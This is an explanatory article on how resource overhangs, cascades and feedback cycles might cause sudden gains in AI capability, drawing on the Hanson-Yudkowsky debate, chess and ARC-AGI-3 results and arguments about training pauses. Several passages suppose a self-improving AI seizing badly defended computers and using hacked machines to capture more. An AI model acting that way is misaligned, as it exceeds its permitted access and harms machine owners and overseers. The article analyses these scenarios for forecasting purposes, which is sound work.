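# Resource overhangs, cascades and feedback cycles as causes of sudden gains in AI capability

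## Three ways a development process can speed up

Technologies mostly improve in small steps, but sometimes a process yields far more in a short time than its record suggested, with about the same effort as before. Resource overhangs, cascades and feedback cycles are three explanations for such a burst. The terms feature in a long-running debate about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems might become far more capable within days or months, but the mechanisms also operate in farming, finance and biological evolution.

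Capability means what an AI system can do, as measured by a stated test or index. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training or running AI systems. An abrupt gain is progress made in one short step that would have taken many years on the earlier trend. For example, if a test score rose by two points a year for a decade and then by twenty points in a month, that month would contain ten years of progress at the old rate. Because each index has its own trend, the same new system can count as an abrupt gain on one index and as ordinary progress on another.

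The definition doesn't specify what causes a burst, but the cause affects what happens next. A burst that draws on a stockpile ends when the stockpile runs out, while one driven by a self-reinforcing process may still be speeding up when people first notice it.

### The 2008 debate

The distinction comes from a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and a transcript of a second debate, held in person in 2011. "Foom" is their word for very fast self-improvement by an AI.

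Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design would probably, at some point, become enormously more capable over weeks or hours, and that the gain would be local, with one system pulling far ahead of everything else. Hanson argued that innovation consists mostly of many small insights from a large community, so a single project is very unlikely to leap from obscurity to dominance.

On 18 November Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. They disagreed less about speed. Hanson thought that past shifts in growth, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, pointed to another shift that would take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to month. Yudkowsky said that most critics objected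 to the "fast" part of his claim, whereas Hanson objected to the "local" part.

Hanson had opened with a thought experiment about a company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve the set again, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart's group spent years building tools for building better tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing much. Hanson accepted that tools can improve one another, but he counted at most three episodes in human history in which this mutual improvement was strong enough, and lasted long enough, to change the growth rate of the world economy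 substantially.

Yudkowsky then had to explain why an AI would fare differently from Engelbart's team. As part of his answer, he listed five sources of discontinuity, which were cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and magic. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (24 November 2008) discusses the first three, and he took up the other two the next day. He defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He uses "magic" to mean advances that nobody at the time can foresee. People in Victorian Britain, for example, might have predicted flying machines but hardly nanotechnology.

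On 1 December Yudkowsky added resource overhangs and "roughness" to the list. By roughness he meant that good improvements may be unevenly distributed, so that a long easy stretch follows a hard one or the reverse. A day later, in "Hard Takeoff", he described two forms an overhang might take. One was the resource bonanza, a sudden gain in computing power that an AI might get by renting machines or seizing badly defended ones. The other was the hardware overhang. He argued that computers already ran very fast, and nobody yet knew how to use that speed for thinking.

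Roughness is worth considering because it is the most ordinary explanation of an abrupt gain and needs no special mechanism. Researchers may just have reached a stretch of easier problems.

### Overhangs, cascades and cycles

Yudkowsky's post of 1 December also contains a scheme that helps to distinguish the mechanisms. It treats AI development as a search for improvements and splits the speed of that search into slope, resources and efficiency. Slope is the number and quality of the improvements within reach. Resources are the computing power, data and trials available for the search. Efficiency is how well the searcher uses those resources. In this scheme, a team of constant size can speed up because better improvements come within reach, because it gets more resources, or because it gets better at searching.

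A **resource overhang** is a stock of usable but unused input, such as compute or data, that a new method can exploit at once. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky describes it as a big bucket of resources behind a locked door. For example, suppose a town's reservoir fills for ten years before anyone lays a water main. The town can use ten years of rain in its first summer with running water, but after that it gets only the rain that falls. The size of the gain depends on how much water had collected, and hardly at all on how good the plumbing is. A modest improvement in method can therefore have a very large effect if the unused stock is big enough.

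In a **cascade**, each improvement makes a different one possible or easier. A child who learns to read can then learn arithmetic from a book, and with arithmetic can keep a shop's accounts. In Yudkowsky's historical example, settled farming produced regular trade, trade produced records of debts, and those records became writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which could support people who spent their lives on one subject. No step in such a chain requires anyone to work harder than before. Yudkowsky compares it to falling up a flight of stairs while walking at a constant rate. Each stair brings the next one within reach, and the result looks like a jump from a distance.

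A **feedback cycle** is a repeatable process whose output becomes its own input. Yudkowsky gives the example of a bond that pays $10 of interest each year. If the investor spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, to $20 after two years and $30 after three. If the investor buys more bonds with each payment, the holding grows by compound interest. The interest rate is the same in both cases, but growth accelerates in the second because reinvesting turns the output into new input. Feedback cycles can also grow much faster than compound interest, or stall.

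Whether a cycle grows or stalls depends on its multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of further events of the same kind that one event triggers. If *k* is below one, each round contains fewer events than the last and the process dies away, while if *k* is above one, each round contains more. Yudkowsky borrowed the quantity from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes, and illustrated it with the experimental reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Cycles can produce abrupt changes even though the same thing happens in every round, because a slight change in the parts can move *k* from just under one to just over it, and a process that would have died away then grows.

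The table sets the mechanisms side by side.

| Mechanism | What changes | Can it repeat? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource overhang | The stock of input in use | Only after a new stock has built up | The stock runs out |
| Cascade | The set of improvements within reach | Each link happens once, though the chain may go on | The latest improvement opens up nothing new |
| Feedback cycle | The growth law, because output now adds to input | Yes, the same step recurs | *k* falls below one, for instance because some other input runs short |

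Cascades and cycles differ in degree. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* treats cycles as a special case of cascades "with very high regularity". Farming led to writing once, and more farming would not have led to a second such invention. Yudkowsky's example of an extremely regular process is a craftsman who turns one potato and an hour of labour into a potato clock, sells it for two potatoes, and starts again. This cycle is regular enough that an economist can measure its return after watching it for a week.

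Scientific research falls somewhere between a cascade and a cycle. Discoveries lead to more discoveries, but each differs from the last, and there is no common unit in which to count them. Repeating Newton's work on the calculus would not produce a calculus twice as powerful. Similarly, a programmer cannot keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a self-improving AI is therefore not directly comparable to a pile of uranium. He proposed asking how many further improvements each improvement triggers on average (*k*), provided that they trigger one another regularly enough. This condition matters because an average over events that differ greatly in size is a poor guide to the next round. A run of improvements that looks like a cycle with *k* above one may turn out to be a cascade that is about to end.

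### Recursion and the intelligence explosion

In Yudkowsky's list, recursion is a feedback cycle in which the process improves the improver. Compound interest does not qualify, because it makes the investor richer but no better at choosing investments. Yudkowsky's example is an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI may see this as an ordinary programming problem, but if its own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself and work on the next problem with a better memory. In the scheme above, recursion makes the search more efficient.

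The idea is much older than the 2008 debate. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. His term is now the usual name for runaway improvement by machines that design better machines.

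Good's argument contains a largely implicit loop, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* spells out. A first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its predecessor at intellectual work, including AI research. The paper uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, including for situations in which people still do almost all of the research. "Research loop" is a convenient name for the same broad idea, a feedback cycle in which AI systems help to build better ones.

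In 2008, Yudkowsky wanted to use "self-improvement" more narrowly. Many people had told him that humanity had long been improving itself. He replied that using agriculture to support more professional inventors differs from directly rewriting one's own source code. Science changed what people knew and how they investigated, but not the brain's circuitry. He thought people had to recognize these as two separate processes before they could argue about whether they behave alike.

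Hanson doubted that the second process needed its own theory. Economists already have detailed models of how products improve, and he thought the redesign of an AI's parts would fit into them. In his view, the two men were debating how easily such parts can improve and how much those improvements add to a mind's productivity. Two centuries of industrial growth are a fair guide to the speed of the research loop if it resembles earlier innovation, but are of little use if it differs in kind. Almost no other evidence was available in 2008.

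Recursion does not guarantee an explosion either, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it does. In the comments on his post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (5 December 2008), he wrote that most AIs would not take off. A program that works on itself can remain stuck indefinitely if its improvements are flat or bounded. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, optimising its own code. Another participant replied that it was then an open question which sorts of AI would behave differently. Yudkowsky (2013) also treated the matter as open in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much further a mind improves when it puts its gains in ability back into improving itself.

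## Resource overhangs: unused inputs put to work at once

An overhang forms when a process needs two inputs together and only one is available, as when a town has a reservoir but no water main. The missing input may be a method, a machine or a legal permission. When it becomes available, output jumps, then grows at its old rate from the higher level.

Suppose a laboratory has access to a computer centre that grows by 40% a year, but its program can run on only 1% of the machines. When a programmer removes that limit, the laboratory's usable compute rises a hundredfold at once, as much as in nearly fourteen years of normal growth. It then goes back to growing by 40% a year. On a logarithmic chart, where steady percentage growth is a straight line, putting the unused machines to work appears as a vertical step between two parallel lines. The step is higher when the ratio of available input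 to input already in use is larger.

The World Wide Web spread quickly in the 1990s because of an overhang, according to Steve Newman in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Homes and offices already had computers, many with modems, and the telephone network connected them. The Web gave people a new use for all of it. Newman thinks the AI boom began in a similar way. Before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics processing units (GPUs) a year, mostly for video games. Game graphics and language models both need huge amounts of arithmetic, so manufacturers could redirect chips and factories to AI. Vast amounts of text already existed in digital form, and most office work already happened on computers. Newman reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start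 of 2022.

A thousandfold rise in a little over four years is about fivefold a year, which is very fast but not a single jump. Manufacturers had to switch their production lines and companies had to build data centres before anyone could use the spare capacity. A large stock of unused inputs produces an abrupt gain only if people can start using it quickly.

### What people mean by an overhang

*Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody writes the software. The owners can then divert that hardware to AI, so many powerful systems follow almost immediately after the first. If the software comes while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI costs a great deal to run, and such systems stay rare for a while.

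The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) when discussing how fast an AI might improve after reaching roughly human level. He gave spare hardware as one reason to expect fast improvement. Another was a content overhang, the mass of written material that a machine could absorb as soon as it could read with understanding.

Other writers apply the term to training. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that the author's friends gave several different definitions when asked, the most common being that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post considers this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a forecaster learns nothing from it about the methods people actually have. It instead proposes that a compute overhang exists to the extent that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled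 up". This definition compares the largest run so far with what a developer could assemble at short notice.

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the research institute Epoch AI accepts that investors could in theory pay for several orders of magnitude more compute. But that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars with no certainty of a return, so Epoch AI expects them to increase spending in steps, checking the revenue from a released product before they pay for the next increase. Bigger projects also take longer to complete. On this view, the overhang is much smaller than the amount of compute that money could eventually buy, because only part of that compute could be added quickly.

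A commenter on the *Taboo* post proposed separate terms for overhangs before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work. A pre-AGI overhang exists if somebody could find an algorithm that leads to AGI before training runs reach the largest attainable size. The developer could then scale up the algorithm at once. A post-AGI overhang is the gap between the intelligence of the first AGI and what a better design would achieve with the same training compute. This gap could be large even if every chip in the world were in use, because it comes from the first AGI's inefficient design.

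### How much speed extra resources buy

Putting more resources into a search for improvements rarely speeds it up in proportion. A simple formula for this is

speed = e × R^a

where *R* is the quantity of resources, *e* is how efficiently the searcher uses them, and *a* measures the returns to adding more. If *a* is 1, doubling the resources doubles the speed. If *a* is 0.5, the searcher needs four times the resources to go twice as fast.

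In his 2008 account of the resource bonanza, Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that the changes it had already planned would take another fifty years. It then rents or seizes far more computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the compute might make it only ten times faster, which implies an exponent *a* of 0.25, since 10,000^0.25 = 10. The fifty years of planned work would then take five. The program is no cleverer than before, so *e* hasn't changed.

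The result is very sensitive to the exponent, as the table shows for the same 10,000-fold increase.

| Exponent *a* | Increase in speed | Time for fifty years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times | Under two days |
| 0.5 | 100 times | Six months |
| 0.25 | 10 times | Five years |
| 0.1 | 2.5 times | Twenty years |

Yudkowsky accepted that a bad algorithm may gain almost nothing from more hardware. He said he would not fear Cyc, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, even on a machine the size of the Moon. But he argued that a better design could gain more. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and our ancestors became far more intelligent without an exponential increase in brain tissue. However, natural selection was improving the brain's "software" over the same period, so the comparison doesn't isolate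 the effect of size. Yudkowsky also warned that such biological analogies are unreliable.

More recent models don't establish the exponent's value either. The economist Li Gan assumes *a* = 0.5 for AI research in a scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), rather than estimating it from data.

In this formula, extra resources raise the speed once, and it keeps rising only if *R* or *e* keeps rising. However, the extra resources might also push a self-improving system past the threshold at which its improvements sustain one another.

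### Many copies and faster thinking

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, as hippke noted in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). A developer that has just finished training a model therefore has enough hardware to run many copies at once.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips that can each sustain 4×10^14 operations a second, for a total of 4×10^19. Suppose also that one copy of a model needs 10^13 operations a second. That is about right for a model that has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and produces fifty words or word fragments a second, using two operations per parameter for each fragment. The cluster could then run at most 4 million copies. The real number could be much lower, because the copies also need memory and the chips need time to exchange data.

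Four million copies would do research less than four million times as fast as one copy, because many of them would have the same ideas or wait for the same results. If the returns to adding copies followed the formula above, they would be about 45 times as fast as one copy with an exponent of 0.25, and 2,000 times as fast with an exponent of 0.5. A large hardware overhang can therefore produce a fairly modest gain in results.

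The owner could instead run fewer copies at a higher speed, such as 400,000 copies at ten times the normal pace. This works only up to a point, because some steps in a calculation can't start until earlier ones finish, and extra chips can't shorten that wait. The hardware overhang Yudkowsky had in mind was the speed of this step-by-step work. Processors in 2008 went through about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second. He suspected that the brain needs its enormous number of parallel connections mostly to make up for its slow neurons. He thought that with the right software, a medium-sized cluster could think much faster than a person, even if it had less total computing power than a brain.

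One commenter on his post objected that a few fast processors could not replace the brain's parallel processing. Another pointed out that an AI would have to test its ideas in the physical world, where faster thinking does not speed up experiments. If thinking takes up nine-tenths of a research project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the rest, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times as fast.

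### Unused data

Data can accumulate unused, as hardware can. Yudkowsky suggested that people learn only a fraction of what they could from their existing experimental data, so a better reasoner might make discoveries without running new experiments. Bostrom's content overhang rests on a similar idea, in which the unused data is the unread material on the internet.

Critics of Bostrom's version argued that an AI would probably learn to read well by working through enormous quantities of text, so it would already have used most of the internet by the time it reached human level. Developers have since trained language models this way, and Newman counts digital text among the stocks that contributed to the boom. The criticism applies less to experimental records, because a system may need scientific skill to find anything new in them. Earlier, weaker systems may have read the same records without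 learning much.

### Unused ability in a trained model

An overhang can also exist inside a trained model. Elicitation means getting more out of such a model through prompts, tools or surrounding software, without retraining it. If a model has an ability that its software prevents it from using, installing better software makes that ability usable immediately.

The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that tests how well an AI copes with the unfamiliar. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. In September 2026 the test's maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, stores its notes and carries out its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6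 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize published both results on the same day.

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. The adapter's best run scored higher and cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the Standard harness's best run. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and took less than a third of the time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning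 effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI switched on two settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record became too long. One setting kept the reasoning, and the other summarized old messages instead of deleting them.

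The hidden ability was partly an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so its customers benefited from them before they were included in the test. TNW warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored under the standard harness, though it and many other outlets had printed that comparison. Astra scored 62.7% under that harness, so about 55 of the 92 points between the two published figures remain when both models use the same harness.

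ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and the adapter as a test of how well a model performs with its own maker's tools. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a near-perfect score doesn't show how the model would handle messier problems. A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room for a better harness to improve the result on this test.

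The gap may be similarly large for models other than OpenAI's. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a score of 99.95% with another harness for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose listed score is 30.16%. However, this is the harness developers' own result, and they have an interest in promoting their software.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess can be used to measure an overhang after the fact. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using fairly simple algorithms and an enormous amount of hardware for its time, including 480 special-purpose chess chips. If a modern program can play equally well on a much weaker computer from the same period, then the computers of the 1990s could have played better chess than anyone at the time knew how to program them to play.

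For *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke ran 10,000 simulated matches in which Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, played older programs and slowed-down versions of itself. To imitate slower computers, hippke limited the number of positions the program could examine in each game, then used old benchmark results to match each limit to real machines and their dates.

At full speed on 2019 hardware, Stockfish had an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of about 3,400. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level of 2,850 when it was slowed to about 68 million instructions a second. An ordinary Intel 486 desktop processor from 1994 ran about 70 million, so a desktop computer with modern software could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue did. hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, put Stockfish at about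 3,000 on a typical 1997 processor. The overall estimate was an overhang of about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

One weakness of the method is that hippke kept memory constant, although old machines had very little. Chess programs that use neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI, lost more strength on slow machines than Stockfish did, and some networks would not fit on those machines. If powerful AI also depends on special chips or large memories, much of the world's older hardware may be useless to it.

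Even so, the experiment shows that a very large overhang can exist without anyone noticing, though not that large overhangs cause jumps. Programmers discovered Stockfish's methods one at a time over two decades, testing their ideas on ever faster computers. An abrupt gain in 1994 would have required them to make most of those discoveries at around the same time.

### Would weaker systems use up the overhang first?

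A general objection to overhang arguments is that developers discover how to use a resource gradually. Any AI that becomes powerful by exploiting a stock of hardware or data will probably have slightly weaker predecessors that can exploit some of the same stock. If extra hardware is cheap and useful, developers will already have bought it for the previous system. They then use up the stock over several generations, and progress looks fast but fairly smooth.

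The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this pattern. Better memory tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score before GPT-6 Astra appeared, so the weaker model had already made part of the gain. The growth of AI computing since 2022 also fits, because each new model used more of the spare manufacturing capacity than the last.

Defenders of the overhang argument reply that some resources require a minimum level of ability. A system that can't read gets nothing from a library of any size. A system that can't find security flaws gets no computers by hacking, while one that is just good enough might use the first few machines it hacks to find flaws in many more. A missing insight can work in the same way, because systems can't use the hardware well until the insight is found, and may then go from using it badly to using it well with no intermediate stage.

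This reply is sound but incomplete, because a sudden gain from the overhang now depends on a sudden gain in the ability to use it, which also needs explaining. Reading and hacking both come in degrees, so someone who predicts a jump has to identify a resource that is nearly worthless to a system just below some level of skill and very valuable to one just above it. The case for a jump is stronger for hacking than for reading, since each captured computer can help capture others.

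### Is there idle hardware in 2026?

Much of the spare capacity that existed in 2022 is now in use. Newman wrote in May 2026 that demand for AI was growing faster than the supply of chips. Rental prices for the H100, a four-year-old Nvidia chip, had recently begun to soar after years of decline, because customers wanted every chip they could get. He cited an analyst's forecast that AI would use most of the world's production of ordinary computer memory in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027. In June, however, Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026) reported that some compute was getting cheaper to rent. Demand was still growing, so the lower prices don't imply that machines were idle.

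Some slack remains further up the supply chain. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, the four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips (the parts that do the calculating). Factories could in principle make far more logic chips for AI, but those chips would be of little use without more packaging and memory. New packaging and memory plants take years to build, so the inputs needed to use this overhang can only arrive slowly.

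A chip shortage doesn't rule out an overhang as AI Impacts defines it, because the definition requires only hardware that people can divert, whether or not it is idle. Companies could switch chips that now serve customers to running a better model as soon as one exists. Control of a whole data centre can also change hands quickly. Newman reports that Elon Musk's xAI could not make full use of its giant Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it over to Anthropic.

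The size of today's leading developers limits how much they could gain this way. A 10,000-fold increase in hardware is possible only for a project that starts with 0.01% or less of the hardware it could obtain. A company that already controls 5% of the world's AI compute could increase its share only twentyfold, even by taking over all the rest. With an exponent of 0.5, its research would then go about 4.5 times as fast, and with Yudkowsky's 0.25, only about twice as fast. A small group with a much better algorithm could gain far more, but it would have to compete for scarce chips with companies that can pay more for them.

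### Does pausing AI training build an overhang?

The most practical dispute about overhangs is over proposals to pause the training of more powerful AI systems. If chip makers keep improving and producing hardware during a pause, developers will have much more compute when it ends. They could then train much larger models straight away, and several years of progress might arrive in a few months. Safety researchers would have little time to study each new system, so a pause could leave the world worse off than steady progress.

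The longer the pause, the larger the stock. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 5^*T* during a pause of *T* years. Two weeks add about 6%, which would hardly be noticeable. Six months add about 124%, and a year adds 400%. After five years there would be more than 3,000 times as much compute as at the start.

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for precedents. Most of the graphs came from a database of 135 cost and production records and from 21 historical case studies. He was looking for cases where a steady trend stopped for some outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while an important input kept improving, and where progress then caught up rapidly. He found no good example.

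The closest case was the land speed record for cars. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and apart from a record in 1947, little happened until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose very quickly for two years. It still didn't quite return to the earlier trend, and then progress stopped again. The capacity of optical cables did pause and then catch up, but the technology itself caused that delay, because the next generation of cable needed three separate changes to work together. Heninger left such cases out because they are weak evidence about the effects of a ban. They are more relevant to an overhang that ends with a technical discovery.

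Heninger suggested several reasons why bans might not lead to rapid catch-up. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that seems to have no future, and the workers are slow to come back. A ban can also slow improvement in the input. Racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the engines improved regardless of what happened to the cars. But AI developers are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, and if they stopped buying, chip makers would have less money and less reason to expand. This argument is stronger in 2026 than in 2023, given AI's share of packaging and memory.

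A commenter on the AI Impacts blog replied that other technologies may be poor guides to AI. Progress in most of them is limited by research into the technology itself, which stops during a ban. AI may instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper even if training paused.

A pause that limited only the largest training runs would leave researchers free to improve their algorithms on smaller ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past innovations researchers could have found under various limits on compute, and concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Better algorithms would accumulate alongside the hardware during the pause, and developers could use both at once when it ended.

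Gan's *Risk Ceilings* models a pause in AI development during which hardware growth continues unchanged. The scenario starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months without a pause. Compute doubles every six months, so after a 12-month pause at the start, a developer has four times as much compute and does research twice as fast at the same level of capability. Gan's equations imply that the remaining work then takes about 11 months instead of 18. The final system arrives roughly five months late, so the developer makes up more than half of the lost year but does not return instantly to the old trend.

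Whether this catching up is dangerous depends on what creates the risk. In Gan's scenario, an early pause slightly reduces the chance of a catastrophe even if nobody learns anything from it, because the developer later spends less time at the most dangerous levels of capability. Pauses that begin after about month 13 increase the chance instead. Gan also assumes that the risk of each advance depends only on its size. If rapid advances are riskier than slow ones of the same size, the extra compute could make a pause harmful, which is the concern behind most warnings about overhangs.

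Overhangs also make an agreement between rival countries harder to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers a leading country and a rival that is six months behind. At the start of a joint pause, the rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of growth in compute, it would need only 5.7 months, even though neither side's AI has improved. Inspectors would therefore have less time to detect cheating as the pause went on. The figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the catch-up time would shrink as long as the stock of hardware kept growing.

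Both of Gan's papers assume that a pause has no effect on the growth of compute, which Heninger disputes. If Heninger is right, a pause could hold back progress even after it ends. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) implies that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of AI time horizons (the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete). The model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, and it rules out AI speeding up its own software research without more hardware.

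The two sides of the dispute are closer than they seem. If a one-year pause halved the growth rate of compute, measured in doublings, the stock would rise by about 124% instead of 400%, leaving an overhang that is smaller but not negligible. Lost talent and new regulations might still prevent developers from using it quickly. The effect on investment would also depend on what the pause covered. A ban on large training runs would still let companies sell access to their existing models, and with customers already competing for chips in 2026, that business alone could keep chip factories busy. A ban that also covered the use of existing models would remove much of the demand for chips.

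## Cascades: one improvement opens the way to others

A cascade can produce a burst of progress without a stockpile or any extra effort. Suppose an engineering team normally needs twelve months to find a useful improvement. Suppose one of these makes nine others easy, and each of those takes only a month. The team then makes ten improvements in 21 months, instead of the ten years they would have taken at its usual rate. When the easy ones run out, it goes back to finding one a year.

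### From farming to writing

Hanson was interested in farming mainly because economic growth sped up enormously around the time it began. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky was more interested in what farming led to. He doubted that a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as much new thought, especially before writing and telephones, and suspected that specialization mattered more. He wrote that one person who thinks about a subject for a lifetime may achieve more than a hundred farmers who think about it now and then.

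A commenter under the post, evidently Hanson, accepted that writing was part of the cascade but found it historically implausible as the main cause of faster growth. He thought specialization was more promising, though still hard to see as the main cause. Another reader pointed out that fairly small groups of nomads seem to have contributed riding, stirrups and high-quality bows, which counts against crediting either large populations or specialists. The same reader distrusted the ancient population figures used in the discussion, since scholars' estimates for the Americas in 1491 differed by more than a factor of ten.

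The links in the chain are plausible, because a society can't feed full-time scribes without surplus food. It is much harder to say how much each link contributed to the later speed-up. The cascade was also slow by ordinary standards, since several thousand years passed between the first farms and the first writing. It looks abrupt only compared with the much longer period before farming.

### From apes to humans

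Yudkowsky's other example is the split between the human and chimpanzee lines. He guessed that modelling other individuals improved our ancestors' ability to model themselves, which eventually made language possible. He suggested that language then led to politics, in which outwitting rivals was an advantage, and that wit became attractive to mates. He ended the list with "or something", because fossils don't show what happened in what order. He mainly argued that many improvements followed one another in the human line and that this series never started in chimpanzees.

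Comparisons of human and chimpanzee brains show no single new part that could explain the difference in ability. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains but have much the same layout. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains also grew gradually. The supplement concludes that small changes carried humans across at least one threshold, and that nobody knows which changes mattered.

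The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so natural selection favors a smaller one whenever it would do. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper compares this to lighting, where people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on electricity when they get more efficient bulbs. Similarly, if our ancestors had already been thinking as well as was useful to them, better neural "software" would have led to smaller brains. Their brains grew instead, so some of the improvements in their brains must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. A cascade requires this kind of effect, though the evidence doesn't show how strong it was.

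Human evolution fits the idea of constant effort less well. In 2008 Yudkowsky said that natural selection had not sped up during human evolution. But in the chain he suggested, politics increased the selection pressure for outwitting others, and by 2013 he thought that selection pressures had almost certainly increased, perhaps by a lot. If so, cleverness increased the reward for further cleverness, and human evolution was partly a feedback cycle.

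In Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson instead attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture, meaning the knowledge that individuals pass on to one another. Chimpanzees have some culture, but humans had language to transmit it precisely, and free hands and wider ranges made it more useful. He argues that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of these advantages, after which knowledge accumulates. On this account, human dominance doesn't require any great improvement in how an individual brain thinks. An AI might not get the same gain, because people have already crossed the threshold and AI developers start with the accumulated knowledge.

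Yudkowsky replied that culture and individual intelligence depend on each other. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between brains would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. He accepted that humans may have crossed a threshold for accumulating knowledge, but doubted that they had already gained most of the possible benefit. People can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another or duplicate their best scientists, and AI systems might be able to do both. But he conceded that the first 1% of the ability to share knowledge might be more useful than the remaining 99%.

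A single case can show that something is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that he had "a sample size of one", produced by a process very different from human thought. There is also a selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the outcome.

Yudkowsky illustrates the selection effect with people who have five hours to pick five locks, each of which takes longer than five hours on average. The few who succeed will tend to have spent about the same time on each lock, even if one is ten times harder than another. So the time a very unlikely step took on Earth is a poor guide to its difficulty. But if evolution had to get through several such steps, they should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, and the time between the earliest human-like apes and modern humans is too short to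 plausibly be one of the gaps between them. This is some evidence that the evolution of modern humans from those apes was not a rare fluke, but engineers may find quite different steps difficult.

### How long a chain lasts

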